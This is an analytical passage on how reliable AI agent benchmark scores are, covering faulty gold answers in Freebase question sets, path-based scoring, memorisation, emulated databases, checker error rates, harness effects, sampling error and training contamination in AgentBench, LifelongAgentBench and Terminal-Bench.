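Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked more than 1,000 question–answer pairs from 16 graph question sets. Two annotators with experience in the field reviewed each pair independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They looked at whether the recorded answer was factually correct, whether the question was clear, and whether the query, if there was one, matched the question. On average, only 57% of the pairs were correct. The audit covered all three sources of AgentBench's questions:

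| Question set | Pairs checked | Correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GrailQA | 60 | 30% | 20% to 43% |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 300 | 49% | 44% to 55% |
| GraphQuestions | 60 | 70% | 57% to 80% |

The intervals are wide, but even the top of GrailQA's range is low. Although most of GrailQA's answers appear to be wrong, Terrenzi and Ayvaz's agent scored 87.4% on a sample of it and 81.6% on ComplexWebQuestions, with no training on either question set. Even if the agent gave the recorded answer for every correct pair, it must also have done so for about four fifths of the faulty pairs in GrailQA and almost two thirds of those in ComplexWebQuestions.

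Lenient matching under Hits@1 explains some of this. The main reason is probably that Zhang and colleagues compared the answers with the real world, while the agent searches the graph that the answers came from. Their examples show how differently the faults affect an agent with AgentBench's tools:

| Fault | Example | Can the agent still match the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated answer | The president of Peru "now" is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016 | Yes, because the old graph gives the same name |
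| Missing answers | Only one fossil is listed for the Eocene | Yes, if the graph links only that one |
| Unclear name | A question asks who designed "NA" | Yes, because the task supplies the entity |
| Answer of the wrong kind | A question about a time zone has forms of government as its answer | Only through a link that the question doesn't suggest |
| Unintelligible question | How many times has a UTC offset of 12.75 "been offset"? | Only by guessing |

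The published error rates combine all these faults, so they don't show what share of tasks are broken for an agent that works inside the graph. That share is probably well below GrailQA's 70%. But a person who asks the agent about Peru's president still gets the wrong name, and the benchmark counts that answer as a success.

Freebase has not been maintained since 2016, so nobody corrects its errors or adds new facts, and its answers become more outdated every year. Any question about a current spouse, job or leader may be affected. A model trained on recent text may have learned the current answer, but it has to submit the one in the graph. Moving the questions to Wikidata, which volunteers still maintain and many newer benchmarks use, is also difficult. Zhang and colleagues note that the conversions introduce mismatches between entities.

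Copies of Freebase can also differ. Terrenzi and Ayvaz kept its non-English triples, while Think-on-Graph's set-up removes them. This should rarely change which entities a link leads to, but it could change the result of a query that counts names or other text values.

### Right sets from wrong paths

Suppose a question asks which country a novelist was born in. One agent follows the link to her birthplace and then to its country. Another follows the link for her nationality. For most people both paths end at the same country, so both agents would usually pass, even though the second answered a different question.

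Such coincidences are most likely when the answer is a single entity from a small group, such as countries, languages or genders. A wrong relation rarely returns the same set of 40 films as the right one. To expose the mistake, a benchmark could use entities for which the two paths give different answers, such as a novelist who changed nationality. GrailQA's method makes this practical, since its program already replaces the entities in a logical form with others of the same kind.

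The same problem arises when training rewards an agent only for reaching the right answer. *Reward on Path* (2026) gives an example from ComplexWebQuestions in which several paths reach plausible answers. A reward based only on the answer doesn't distinguish between these paths, so the method learns a separate preference among them.

Some benchmarks compare paths directly. *SPARK* (2026) reports accuracy and a path F1, which measures the overlap between the links a model refers to and the recorded ones. It treats high accuracy with low path F1 as a sign that the model bypassed the intended reasoning. Jo and Choi (2026), in *HiddenPathQA*, calculated a similar score for eight methods, including Think-on-Graph. With GPT-5-mini, Think-on-Graph's path F1 was 34.9 over all questions and only 39.3 over those it answered correctly, so many of its right answers came with a path quite unlike the recorded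 one. Some of these answers were probably guessed or recalled from memory, as the questions are multiple-choice with five options. Others may have come from equally valid paths, which can score poorly because they are compared with only one recorded path.

The recorded path can reach the right answer by coincidence. One of Jo and Choi's questions is which disease betaxolol hydrochloride can treat. Their path goes from the drug to a protein it interacts with, then to the gene for that protein, and then to a disease associated with the gene, arterial hypertension. The answer is right, since betaxolol is a blood-pressure drug. But a drug doesn't treat every disease associated with the gene for its target, and it may even make one worse. An agent that followed a link from the drug to the conditions it treats would justify the answer better but get a lower path F1, because its path would differ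 from the recorded one.

### More than one good answer

*Reward on Path* also discusses the question "Who were Demeter's siblings?" from WebQSP, a set of search queries. The recorded answer is Zeus. *Reward on Path* treats a path through Demeter's parents to their children as spurious and prefers one that uses a sibling relation. But a sibling is a parent's child, so the path through the parents is a reasonable reading. The recorded answer is weaker because it gives only one of Demeter's five siblings in Greek myth. An agent that returned all five would get an F1 of 0.33 and fail the exact match. If it went through the parents using AgentBench's tools, it would also return Demeter herself and have no way to remove her.

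Terrenzi and Ayvaz measured how much this can matter on SimpleQuestions. Its developers wrote each question from a single fact and recorded only that fact's object as the answer. For "name a film directed by X", the record therefore has one film, even if the director made thirty. Terrenzi and Ayvaz also counted an answer as valid if the first entity returned was any object of the right subject and relation:

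| Entities in the largest set the agent retrieved | Questions | Matches the record | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 710 | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| 6 to 100 | 134 | 64.2% | 81.3% |
| More than 100 | 156 | 9.0% | 80.8% |

On questions with many right answers, the official score mostly measures whether the agent picks the same one as the annotator. It also exaggerates the differences between agents. Think-on-Graph trailed Terrenzi and Ayvaz's agent by 24 percentage points under the official score, but by 13 when any valid name counted.

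AgentBench doesn't use SimpleQuestions. Its recorded answers are sets that come from running a logical form, which should avoid this fault. Questions that can be read in two ways, like the one about Demeter's siblings, can still be a problem.

### What a model can answer from memory

Language models can answer many of these questions without a graph. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1-mini reached an F1 of 47.7 on WebQSP without access to the graph. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o correctly answered 90% of the trivia questions in FreeBaseQA from memory. If a benchmark accepts answers as text, part of an agent's score may come from memory rather than from searching the graph.

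The variable format prevents an agent from answering from memory. An agent that remembers who designed a rocket engine can't submit the name and has to find a sequence of calls that leads to the designer. It can also do little to check its result against memory, except call `count` to see whether the set has a plausible size.

Memory can still help a model choose relations. Freebase is public, and so are many of GrailQA's questions with their logical forms, so a model may have been trained on the relation names or even on the logical form for the question it is answering. It could then recognise the right relation in a long list without working out what the names mean. Requiring the answer to be a variable doesn't show whether this happened.

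Jo and Choi tested how much models rely on memory by replacing entity names with meaningless codes. They kept the names of relations and of general types, such as "hereditary disorder". Without the graph, the accuracy of two models fell from 64% to 69% on the original questions to 23% to 26% on the coded ones, about the same as always choosing the most frequent option. Methods that use the graph also lost accuracy. With GPT-5-mini, Jo and Choi's best method fell from 82.5% to 59.6%.

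Memorisation doesn't explain all of that loss, because replacing a name like "Westminster Abbey" with a code also removes a clue to what kind of thing it is. Even models that were given the recorded path along with the question lost 5 to 8 points. The test also leaves relation names unchanged, so models can still rely on any they have memorised. Renaming relations would be the graph equivalent of renaming an agent's actions, but it's harder to do fairly because the new names would have to preserve the original meanings.

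### When there is no database

All of this assumes that the agent's calls run on a real graph. For users without a Freebase server, OpenJarvis has a degraded mode that emulates the graph's replies from the ground-truth sequence. The sequence lists only the calls, so it provides very little information about what the replies should contain.

The first two recorded calls for the talk-radio question list the relations of Talk radio and follow `broadcast.genre.content`. In the real graph, the list would be long: Terrenzi and Ayvaz found a median of roughly 170 relations per list in their experiments. The recorded sequence confirms only one relation, the one in the next call. If the emulator lists only that relation, it removes the choice between relations, which is most of the difficulty.

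There are two simple ways to build such an emulator. It can give the recorded replies in order, whatever the agent asks, or it can look up each call in the record and reject calls it doesn't find. OpenJarvis stores a position in the list of recorded actions, which suggests that it goes through them in order. The table shows what each design would do to four agents on the talk-radio question:

| Agent | Replies in order | Replies by lookup |
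|---|---|---|
| Makes the recorded calls | Passes | Passes |
| Starts with Weekend Edition Sunday instead of Talk radio | Gets relations that belong to Talk radio | Passes only if the emulator keeps the recorded variable numbers |
| Uses a different relation that leads to the same set | Passes, although nothing tested the relation | Fails, although the path is valid |
| Uses a wrong relation | May pass | Fails, as it should |

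Replying in order can therefore pass an agent that gives a wrong answer, and replying by lookup fails agents that answer correctly. Both methods measure how closely an agent follows the recorded path, even though the variable format was supposed to make following it unnecessary. Scores from the degraded mode shouldn't appear in the same table as scores from a real database.

A small piece of the real graph would be a better substitute. Jo and Choi extract one for each of their questions, starting from the entities the question mentions and including the recorded path. Together, the pieces contain about 68,000 entities, compared with Freebase's 45 million. An agent can then follow wrong paths, or many of the valid alternatives to the recorded path, and get true replies. The task is still somewhat easier than on the full graph, because there are fewer wrong paths to follow.

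### Newer graphs, interfaces and answer checks

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 address one or more of these problems:

| Design | Graph | How the agent or model finds facts | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench | Freebase | Seven tools that return variables | F1 with the recorded set |
| KGQAGen-10k | Wikidata | Any method | A text match, or a language model's judgment that the meaning is the same |
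| HiddenPathQA | Wikidata | Any method, on a small piece of the graph | The right option out of five |
| *Delegate or Pay* | Freebase | Goals in plain language | Hits@1 on text |

Zhang and colleagues built KGQAGen-10k in response to their audit. GPT-4.1 explores Wikidata outward from an entity until it has enough facts for a question with at least two links. It then writes the question, the answer, the supporting facts and a SPARQL query. The software runs the query and keeps the question only if the result matches the answer, allowing up to three attempts to repair the query. Of 15,451 questions, 10,787 passed. Zhang and colleagues checked 300 of these and judged 289 (96%) correct.

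Anyone can also rerun the queries on a newer copy of Wikidata to update answers that have gone out of date. But the same model writes the question, the answer and the query, so the query and the answer can agree even when the question is badly worded, just as a solution and a checker in a shell task can agree when they share a mistake. Only the manual check can find these badly worded questions.

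Answers in KGQAGen-10k are text, so the checker must handle different names for the same thing. WebQSP, for example, records "AUD" as the answer to what the Australian dollar is called, and an exact comparison rejects "Australian dollar". When an answer in KGQAGen-10k fails the exact comparison, GPT-4o-mini checks whether it means the same as the recorded one. Counting the answers accepted this way raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 47% to 57%. AgentBench compares entity identifiers, so it doesn't need such a judge.

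The 1,055 questions in Jo and Choi's HiddenPathQA avoid naming the relations in their paths. Many benchmark questions nearly spell out their path, so an agent can match words in the question to relation names. In HiddenPathQA, "Which condition could Andrew have due to family history?" stands for a path through Andrew's father and grandfather to a hereditary disease. This wording is closer to how people ask, but less precise. A family history also includes the mother's side, and only the list of options rules out a disease from her side.

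Terrenzi and Ayvaz change how the agent queries the graph. The agent writes a goal such as "head coach", and a smaller model picks the matching relation from the list. Unlike an agent in AgentBench, the agent sees the contents of small sets and some names from larger ones, so it can notice an absurd result. It can also filter a set by a condition, but it has no tool for intersecting two sets.

To finish, the agent has to cite facts from the graph, and the software rejects any answer that doesn't occur in them, so the agent can't submit an entity it never retrieved. The software doesn't check whether the cited fact is relevant, so the novelist's nationality would pass as evidence for her country of birth. The agent also writes its answer as text, and Hits@1 scores this text. The software doesn't compare the text with the cited facts, so an agent could cite one entity and be scored on a different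 name that it recalled from memory.

*Compositional Chain-of-Relations* instead combines correctness with grounding, or how far each answer rests on facts from the graph, in a single score. GPT-4.1-mini gets an F1 of 47.7 when answering from memory, but 0 on the combined score. That is the right result for a test of searching, though a user who only wants the answer may not care where it came from.

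## What a success rate on these benchmarks measures

In 2023 GPT-4 solved 42.4% of AgentBench's shell tasks and got an average F1 of 58.8 on its graph questions. Both were the best results among the 27 models that Liu and colleagues tested, whose averages were 10.8 and 13.9. It is tempting to read a high score as a sign that a model could look after a real machine or search a real database. That inference needs four premises:

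1. The tasks represent the work.
2. The verdicts are right.
3. The harness (the prompts, limits and tools around the model) doesn't favour some models over others.
4. The model didn't learn the answers in training.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, give a checklist that covers much of this. Its two central terms are task validity, which means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability in question, and outcome validity, which means that the checker passes an agent if and only if it did the task. If both hold,

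$$\text{ability} \iff \text{task done} \iff \text{pass}.$$

A success rate can overstate or understate an agent's ability. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, some requests are deliberately impossible, and the agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returns only empty replies therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. In OSWorld, which tests computer use, website changes after the benchmark's release broke 13 of 46 browser tasks, lowering one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points.

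Zhu and colleagues assessed ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. AgentBench, LifelongAgentBench and Terminal-Bench were not among the ten, but some of the checks on Zhu and colleagues' checklist are easy to apply to them. One is whether a benchmark has an automatic solver that proves each task can be done. Terminal-Bench meets this with its reference solutions, but AgentBench makes them optional and LifelongAgentBench's printed shell samples have none.

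*Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports a newer benchmark's results against the checklist and names the lack of a human baseline as its main gap. The result tables for AgentBench and LifelongAgentBench also contain only models. Without a human baseline, it's hard to say whether 42.4% is poor or about what a human administrator would achieve in eight rounds.

### The mix of tasks

LifelongAgentBench's graph questions show how much a score depends on which tasks a benchmark includes. Zheng and colleagues report success rates for each length of ground-truth sequence, from two actions to nine. If $p_L$ is the success rate at length $L$ and $w_L$ is the share of tasks with that length, the overall score is

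$$s = \sum_L w_L\,p_L.$$

The benchmark seems to have 50 questions for each length from 2 to 8 actions and 46 questions of length 9, whereas 62% of the 30,729 questions in the source pool have length 2. The table applies three sets of weights to the same success rates. The last row uses AgentBench's rule of keeping only questions with at least five actions.

| Mix of lengths | No earlier examples | 16 earlier successes in the prompt |
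|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal numbers, as in the benchmark | 26% | 41% |
| As in the source pool | 47% | 77% |
| As in the pool, five actions or more | 13% | 30% |

The agent's ability is the same in every row, but its score ranges from 13% to 47%. Earlier examples appear to raise the score by 15 percentage points on the benchmark but by 30 on the source pool, because they help most with short questions.

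None of these mixes is the correct one. Equal numbers at each length are useful for comparing lengths, while the source pool reflects which logical forms a program generated and students approved. Neither mix represents what people ask. An organisation that knew its own mix could reweight the success rates for each type of task, but most benchmarks don't publish them.

AgentBench's overall score involves another choice of weights. Liu and colleagues divide each model's score in an environment by the average score of all 27 models there, then average the results over eight environments. GPT-4's 42.4 on shell tasks becomes $42.4/10.8 \approx 3.9$, and its overall score is 4.01. It therefore did about four times as well as the average of the 2023 models tested, many of which were small and could barely do the tasks. The same performance would have given a lower overall score if the other models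 had been stronger.

### Sampling error

Even with the right mix, a benchmark contains only a sample of the possible tasks. For $n$ independent tasks and a success rate $p$, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 50 tasks and a success rate near one half, the margin of error is 14 percentage points either way. Graph questions with two, three and four actions could therefore be equally difficult, even though their success rates are 48%, 52% and 56%. Reweighting can increase the error. The 26% in the table above has a margin of about 4 points, but the reweighted 47% has a margin of about 9 because most of its weight falls on 50 short questions.

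Comparing two models on the same tasks requires more than their scores. GPT-4 solved 61 of AgentBench's 144 shell tasks and GPT-3.5 solved 47, a gap of 9.7 points. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that only GPT-4 solved and $c$ the number that only GPT-3.5 solved. The standard error of the gap is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

GPT-4 solved 14 more tasks than GPT-3.5, but the margin of error on that gap depends on which tasks each model solved. If GPT-4 solved every task that GPT-3.5 did, the margin is about 5 points and the gap is clear. If GPT-4 alone solved 40 tasks and GPT-3.5 alone solved 26, the margin is about 11 points and the gap could be due to chance. Publishing each model's result on each task would show which case applies.

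Repeating runs on the same tasks is not a substitute for testing on more tasks. *AgentRL*, which trained and tested models on five AgentBench environments, ran each model four times and reports a shell score of 34.5 for GPT-5, with a standard deviation of 1.0. That standard deviation measures how much the score varies between runs on the same tasks, not how much it would change with different tasks.

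### How wrong verdicts change a comparison

Checkers sometimes reject correct work or accept wrong work, and the recorded answers to graph questions can be wrong too. Suppose an agent truly completes a share $p$ of the tasks, and the checker accepts a share $a$ of correct runs and a share $b$ of wrong ones. The measured success rate is then

$$s = pa + (1-p)b = b + (a-b)p.$$

If the checker's error rates are the same for two agents, the measured gap between their success rates is the true gap multiplied by $a - b$. InterCode's output comparison accepted 65% of equivalent commands ($a$) and about 1% of non-equivalent ones ($b$). At those rates, agents with true success rates of 60% and 40% would score about 39% and 27%. The scores would rank the agents correctly but show a gap of 13 points instead of 20.

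The ranking of agents can also be wrong if the checker's error rate differs between them. A strict checker will wrongly fail an agent that writes unusual but correct solutions more often than one that writes standard solutions.

In Terminal-Bench 2.1, the five task repairs with the largest gains raised average pass rates on their tasks by 52 to 75 percentage points. These repairs alone add about 3.4 points to the average score across all 89 tasks, although no model had improved. Some of them also changed time or memory limits, so not all of the gain was due to wrong verdicts.

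### What the failure shares say about the harness

Liu and colleagues also report how episodes ended:

| Ending | Shell | Graph | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent committed an answer or declared the task done | 75.0% | 30.1% | 37.9% |
| It reached the turn limit or kept repeating itself | 23.9% | 67.9% | 8.0% |
| It broke the required format | 0.0% | 0.0% | 53.3% |

These shares must cover all the models together, because GPT-4 could not have reached an F1 of 58.8 if 67.9% of its own graph episodes had ended without an answer.

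Low scores came mainly from wrong answers on shell tasks and from unfinished episodes on graph questions. Models finished three quarters of their shell episodes but solved only 10.8% of the tasks, so about one finished episode in seven was right. They finished fewer than a third of their graph episodes, but the average F1 of 13.9 out of 100 works out to about 46 per finished episode. Stronger models probably account for most of the finished graph episodes, so giving the weaker ones more turns might not have helped much.

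In the database environment, over half the episodes ended because of a formatting error, with no chance to retry, and these failures are weak evidence of whether a model can write SQL. Liu and colleagues suggest that some models were trained on a similar but slightly different format and used that instead.

When a conversation exceeded about 3,500 tokens by the harness's rough count, the harness also dropped the oldest exchanges and inserted a notice that messages were missing. A graph agent could lose a list of relations this way and have to use a turn to request it again.

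Later results make it difficult to treat the harness as neutral. The table shows scores from *AgentRL*, which uses function calls instead of AgentBench's original text format:

| Model | Shell | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34.5 | 64.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 36.5 | 59.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking | 53.1 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.5 | 26.5 |

GPT-5, from 2025, scores lower on shell tasks here than GPT-4 did in 2023, and 15 points lower than the much weaker Qwen2.5-72B. Extended thinking raises Claude's shell score by 17 points and lowers its graph score by 22. These differences seem unlikely to come mainly from how well the models understand Linux or Freebase. Format, turn limits and when the models tend to stop are more plausible causes, but the scores alone don't show how much each contributes.

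### Token limits that reverse a ranking

Lai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, tested agents under tight limits. On graph tasks, an agent had up to 15 rounds but could write only 128 tokens in the whole episode, an average of fewer than nine per round if it used all 15. It could see at most one earlier successful run. Their method, TokenWorth, uses the verdicts to learn which stored run is worth showing. The simpler alternative in the table retrieves a run whose text resembles the new task.

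| Graph success rate | Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier success shown | 30.7% | 12.7% |
| One shown, chosen by similar text | 11.3% | 31.3% |
| One shown, chosen by TokenWorth | 36.7% | 36.7% |

Qwen2.5-14B leads DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 18 points without an example, trails it by 20 with an example chosen by similarity, and ties with it under TokenWorth. Which model appears better at searching a graph therefore depends on which of these results a leaderboard includes. The example may teach DeepSeek-V4-Flash to keep its replies short, but Lai and colleagues don't test this. They also don't claim that their results hold under other budgets.

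Tight limits on rounds and tokens seem to affect some environments much more than others. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 26.2% of database tasks under Lai and colleagues' limits of three rounds and 128 tokens. *RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 55.0% for the same model with no memory. On shell tasks, the model scored 67.2% under Lai and colleagues' limits of five rounds and 512 tokens, and 64.6% in *RoMeRL*.

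The agent's design also affects the success rate. On LifelongAgentBench's shell tasks, *SkillMAS* lists 59.3% for direct prompting, 62.0% for ReAct (a common method that alternates reasoning with actions), and 76.7% for its own multi-agent system. It warns that its table is not a leaderboard with matched protocols.

### Replaying past successes

LifelongAgentBench's basic test of learning is experience replay, which means adding the agent's most recent successful runs to the prompt. Zheng and colleagues report these success rates for Llama-3.1-8B:

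| Past successes in the prompt | Shell | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 28% |
| 1 | 46% | 35% |
| 4 | 50% | 33% |
| 16 | 50% | Out of memory |
| 32 | 42% | Out of memory |
| 64 | 44% | Out of memory |

Replay helps a little at first but then stops helping, and on shell tasks 32 examples do no better than none. Longer prompts contain more irrelevant material, so a small model may have trouble finding the useful part. Cells marked "out of memory" are runs that exceeded the memory of the researchers' processors, so they reflect the hardware as well as the agent.

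Replaying graph runs as examples takes many tokens because the runs contain long lists of relations. Adding one example raised the average input from about 3,000 tokens to 9,400, and adding 16 raised it to 56,400. Zheng and colleagues therefore tried group self-consistency, which divides the examples into groups, has the model answer once with each group and takes a vote. With 16 groups of one example each, the average input fell to 11,000 tokens and the success rate was 34%.

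Some of the published figures conflict. The table comparing group sizes lists 32% for graph questions with 16 examples in one prompt, but the main results table marks that condition as out of memory. With four examples, the group-size table gives 26% and the main table gives 33%. On database tasks with 16 examples, the two tables give 61% and 75% for the same model. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large on 500 tasks, so some setting probably differed.

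Part of the variation may come from replay. If an agent happens to solve an early task, that run appears in later prompts and can change later results. A single run in one task order therefore shows only one of the results the agent could have had. Mao and colleagues tested their skill-writing system, LifeSkill, in three task orders, and its shell accuracy averaged 64%, with a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points.

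That spread doesn't prove order matters. Mao and colleagues' figures for how well the model retained earlier shell tasks are all multiples of 1/96, which suggests they used about 100 tasks rather than all 500. With 100 tasks, chance could produce a standard deviation of up to about 4.8 points even if order had no effect.

### Second attempts and repeated practice

LifeSkill retries a task after the checker rejects the first attempt, and an experiment by Mao and colleagues indicates that the reported accuracy includes these second attempts. When they switched off the step that trains the acting model, shell accuracy was still 60%, compared with 64% for the full system and 44% for the original model. Since the acting model was unchanged, most of the full system's gain must have come from retrying with a skill.

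When retested on earlier tasks after working through the whole stream, the trained model solved 55.2% of the shell tasks and 28.3% of the graph tasks, compared with 44% and 27% for the original model. The lasting gain is therefore about half the headline figure for shell tasks and close to zero for graph tasks. The model had trained on these tasks, so its success on new ones could be lower.

It is reasonable to measure a second attempt after a rejection if the real job provides a similar signal. An administrator can often see that a website is still down. But they have no script that flags wrong file permissions, so an agent that relies on the benchmark's verdict would not have that help on the job.

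Yang, Chen and colleagues go further and have the agent work through the same 500 shell tasks ten times. Their system, RoMeRL, keeps up to four runs for each task:

- the shortest success;
- the first success that followed a failure;
- the failure that has proved most useful in later attempts;
- the latest failure.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 82.4% of the tasks in the tenth round, compared with 64.6% without memory. By then, the prompt could contain the agent's own earlier solution to the same task. The score is relevant to a job that recurs every week, but it doesn't show how the agent would handle an unfamiliar one.

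The experiment also shows that the model often fails the same tasks repeatedly. If every attempt had an independent 64.6% chance of success, ten attempts would solve practically every task at least once. Without memory, the model solved only 75.6% of tasks in ten attempts, partly because Yang, Chen and colleagues set it to choose its most likely output each time, which made the attempts much alike. With RoMeRL, the model solved 83.8% of tasks at least once and never solved the remaining 81.

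Giving the finished memory to two other models raised GPT-5.4-mini from 67.0% to 81.6% and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 74.0% to 81.4%, so all three models scored within about one point of each other. They may have copied the same stored solutions, since the scores cover all 500 tasks rather than a held-out part. Or many of the remaining tasks may have faulty checkers or unclear instructions, like the samples discussed earlier. Inspecting the 81 unsolved tasks by hand could show whether they do.

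### Training on the benchmark's own environments

*AgentRL* trained open models by reinforcement learning in five AgentBench environments and then tested them in the same five. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 40.5% of the shell tasks, more than GPT-5's 34.5%. The most informative results come from Qwen2.5-14B, which the project also trained on one environment at a time:

| Training | Shell | Graph |
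|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 35.3 |
| Shell tasks only | 39.8 | 25.3 |
| Graph questions only | 40.3 | 72.2 |
| Database tasks only | 43.1 | 26.2 |
| Web shopping only | 40.1 | 30.7 |
| A household text game only | 33.7 | 22.3 |
| All five | 43.6 | 72.8 |

Agents that practised web shopping improved their shell score as much as agents that practised shell tasks. Web shopping doesn't involve commands like `chmod`, so most of the gain on shell tasks probably came from useful skills that both environments require, such as formatting a call, reading a reply and finishing in time, rather than from knowledge of Linux.

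The graph score, by contrast, doubled when the model practised graph questions and fell after each of the other kinds of practice. The model may have learned a general method for following links, or it may have learned Freebase's relation names and the patterns of these questions. Testing it on another graph with unfamiliar relations would help show which.

Training raised Qwen2.5-32B's average over the five AgentBench environments from 37.2 to 70.4, but raised its overall score on the Berkeley function-calling leaderboard only from 59.9 to 61.4. Its score on the leaderboard's multi-turn tasks, which are closest to agent work, rose from 16.2 to 19.2. Some of the improvement transferred, but the AgentBench average greatly overstates how much better the model became at using tools in general.

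### Answers learned in training

A model can also meet the test tasks before anyone tests it. Suppose it has memorised the solutions to a share $c$ of the tasks and would solve a share $q$ of the others. Its measured score is

$$s = c + (1-c)q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{s-c}{1-c}.$$

If a model scores 52% and has memorised a fifth of the tasks, it would solve 40% of new ones. The memorised share is usually unknown, especially for models whose developers don't publish their training data.

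Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark developers to take measures against such contamination. AgentBench originally published 26 shell tasks and 20 graph questions with their answers, and kept its test set of 144 shell tasks and 150 graph questions private. This protects the exact test tasks, but models may still have trained on the public sources they came from. LifelongAgentBench's shell tasks avoid that problem because they are machine-written, but anyone can download the dataset, so models trained after its release may have seen it.

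Renaming the actions, as Gu, Li and colleagues did, can show that a model has memorised an interface. Shell commands such as `groupadd` keep their names, so this method can't show whether a model has memorised which commands solve a particular shell task. New tasks test that more directly. If a model does much worse on them than on old tasks of the same difficulty, it has probably memorised some of the old ones. Matching the difficulty is hard, since a change in the mix of question lengths was enough to lower one knowledge-graph score from 47% to 13%.

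Terminal-Bench reached version 4.0 in little more than a year, and such frequent revision limits how long a leaked solution stays useful. But the developers also changed the time limits and the way they run the tests, so scores from different versions don't form a single record of progress. A lower score on a newer version could result from harder tasks, stricter checkers or less memorisation. A small set of tasks also makes each score less certain. With one attempt at each of the 66 tasks in version 4.0, a success rate near one half has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.
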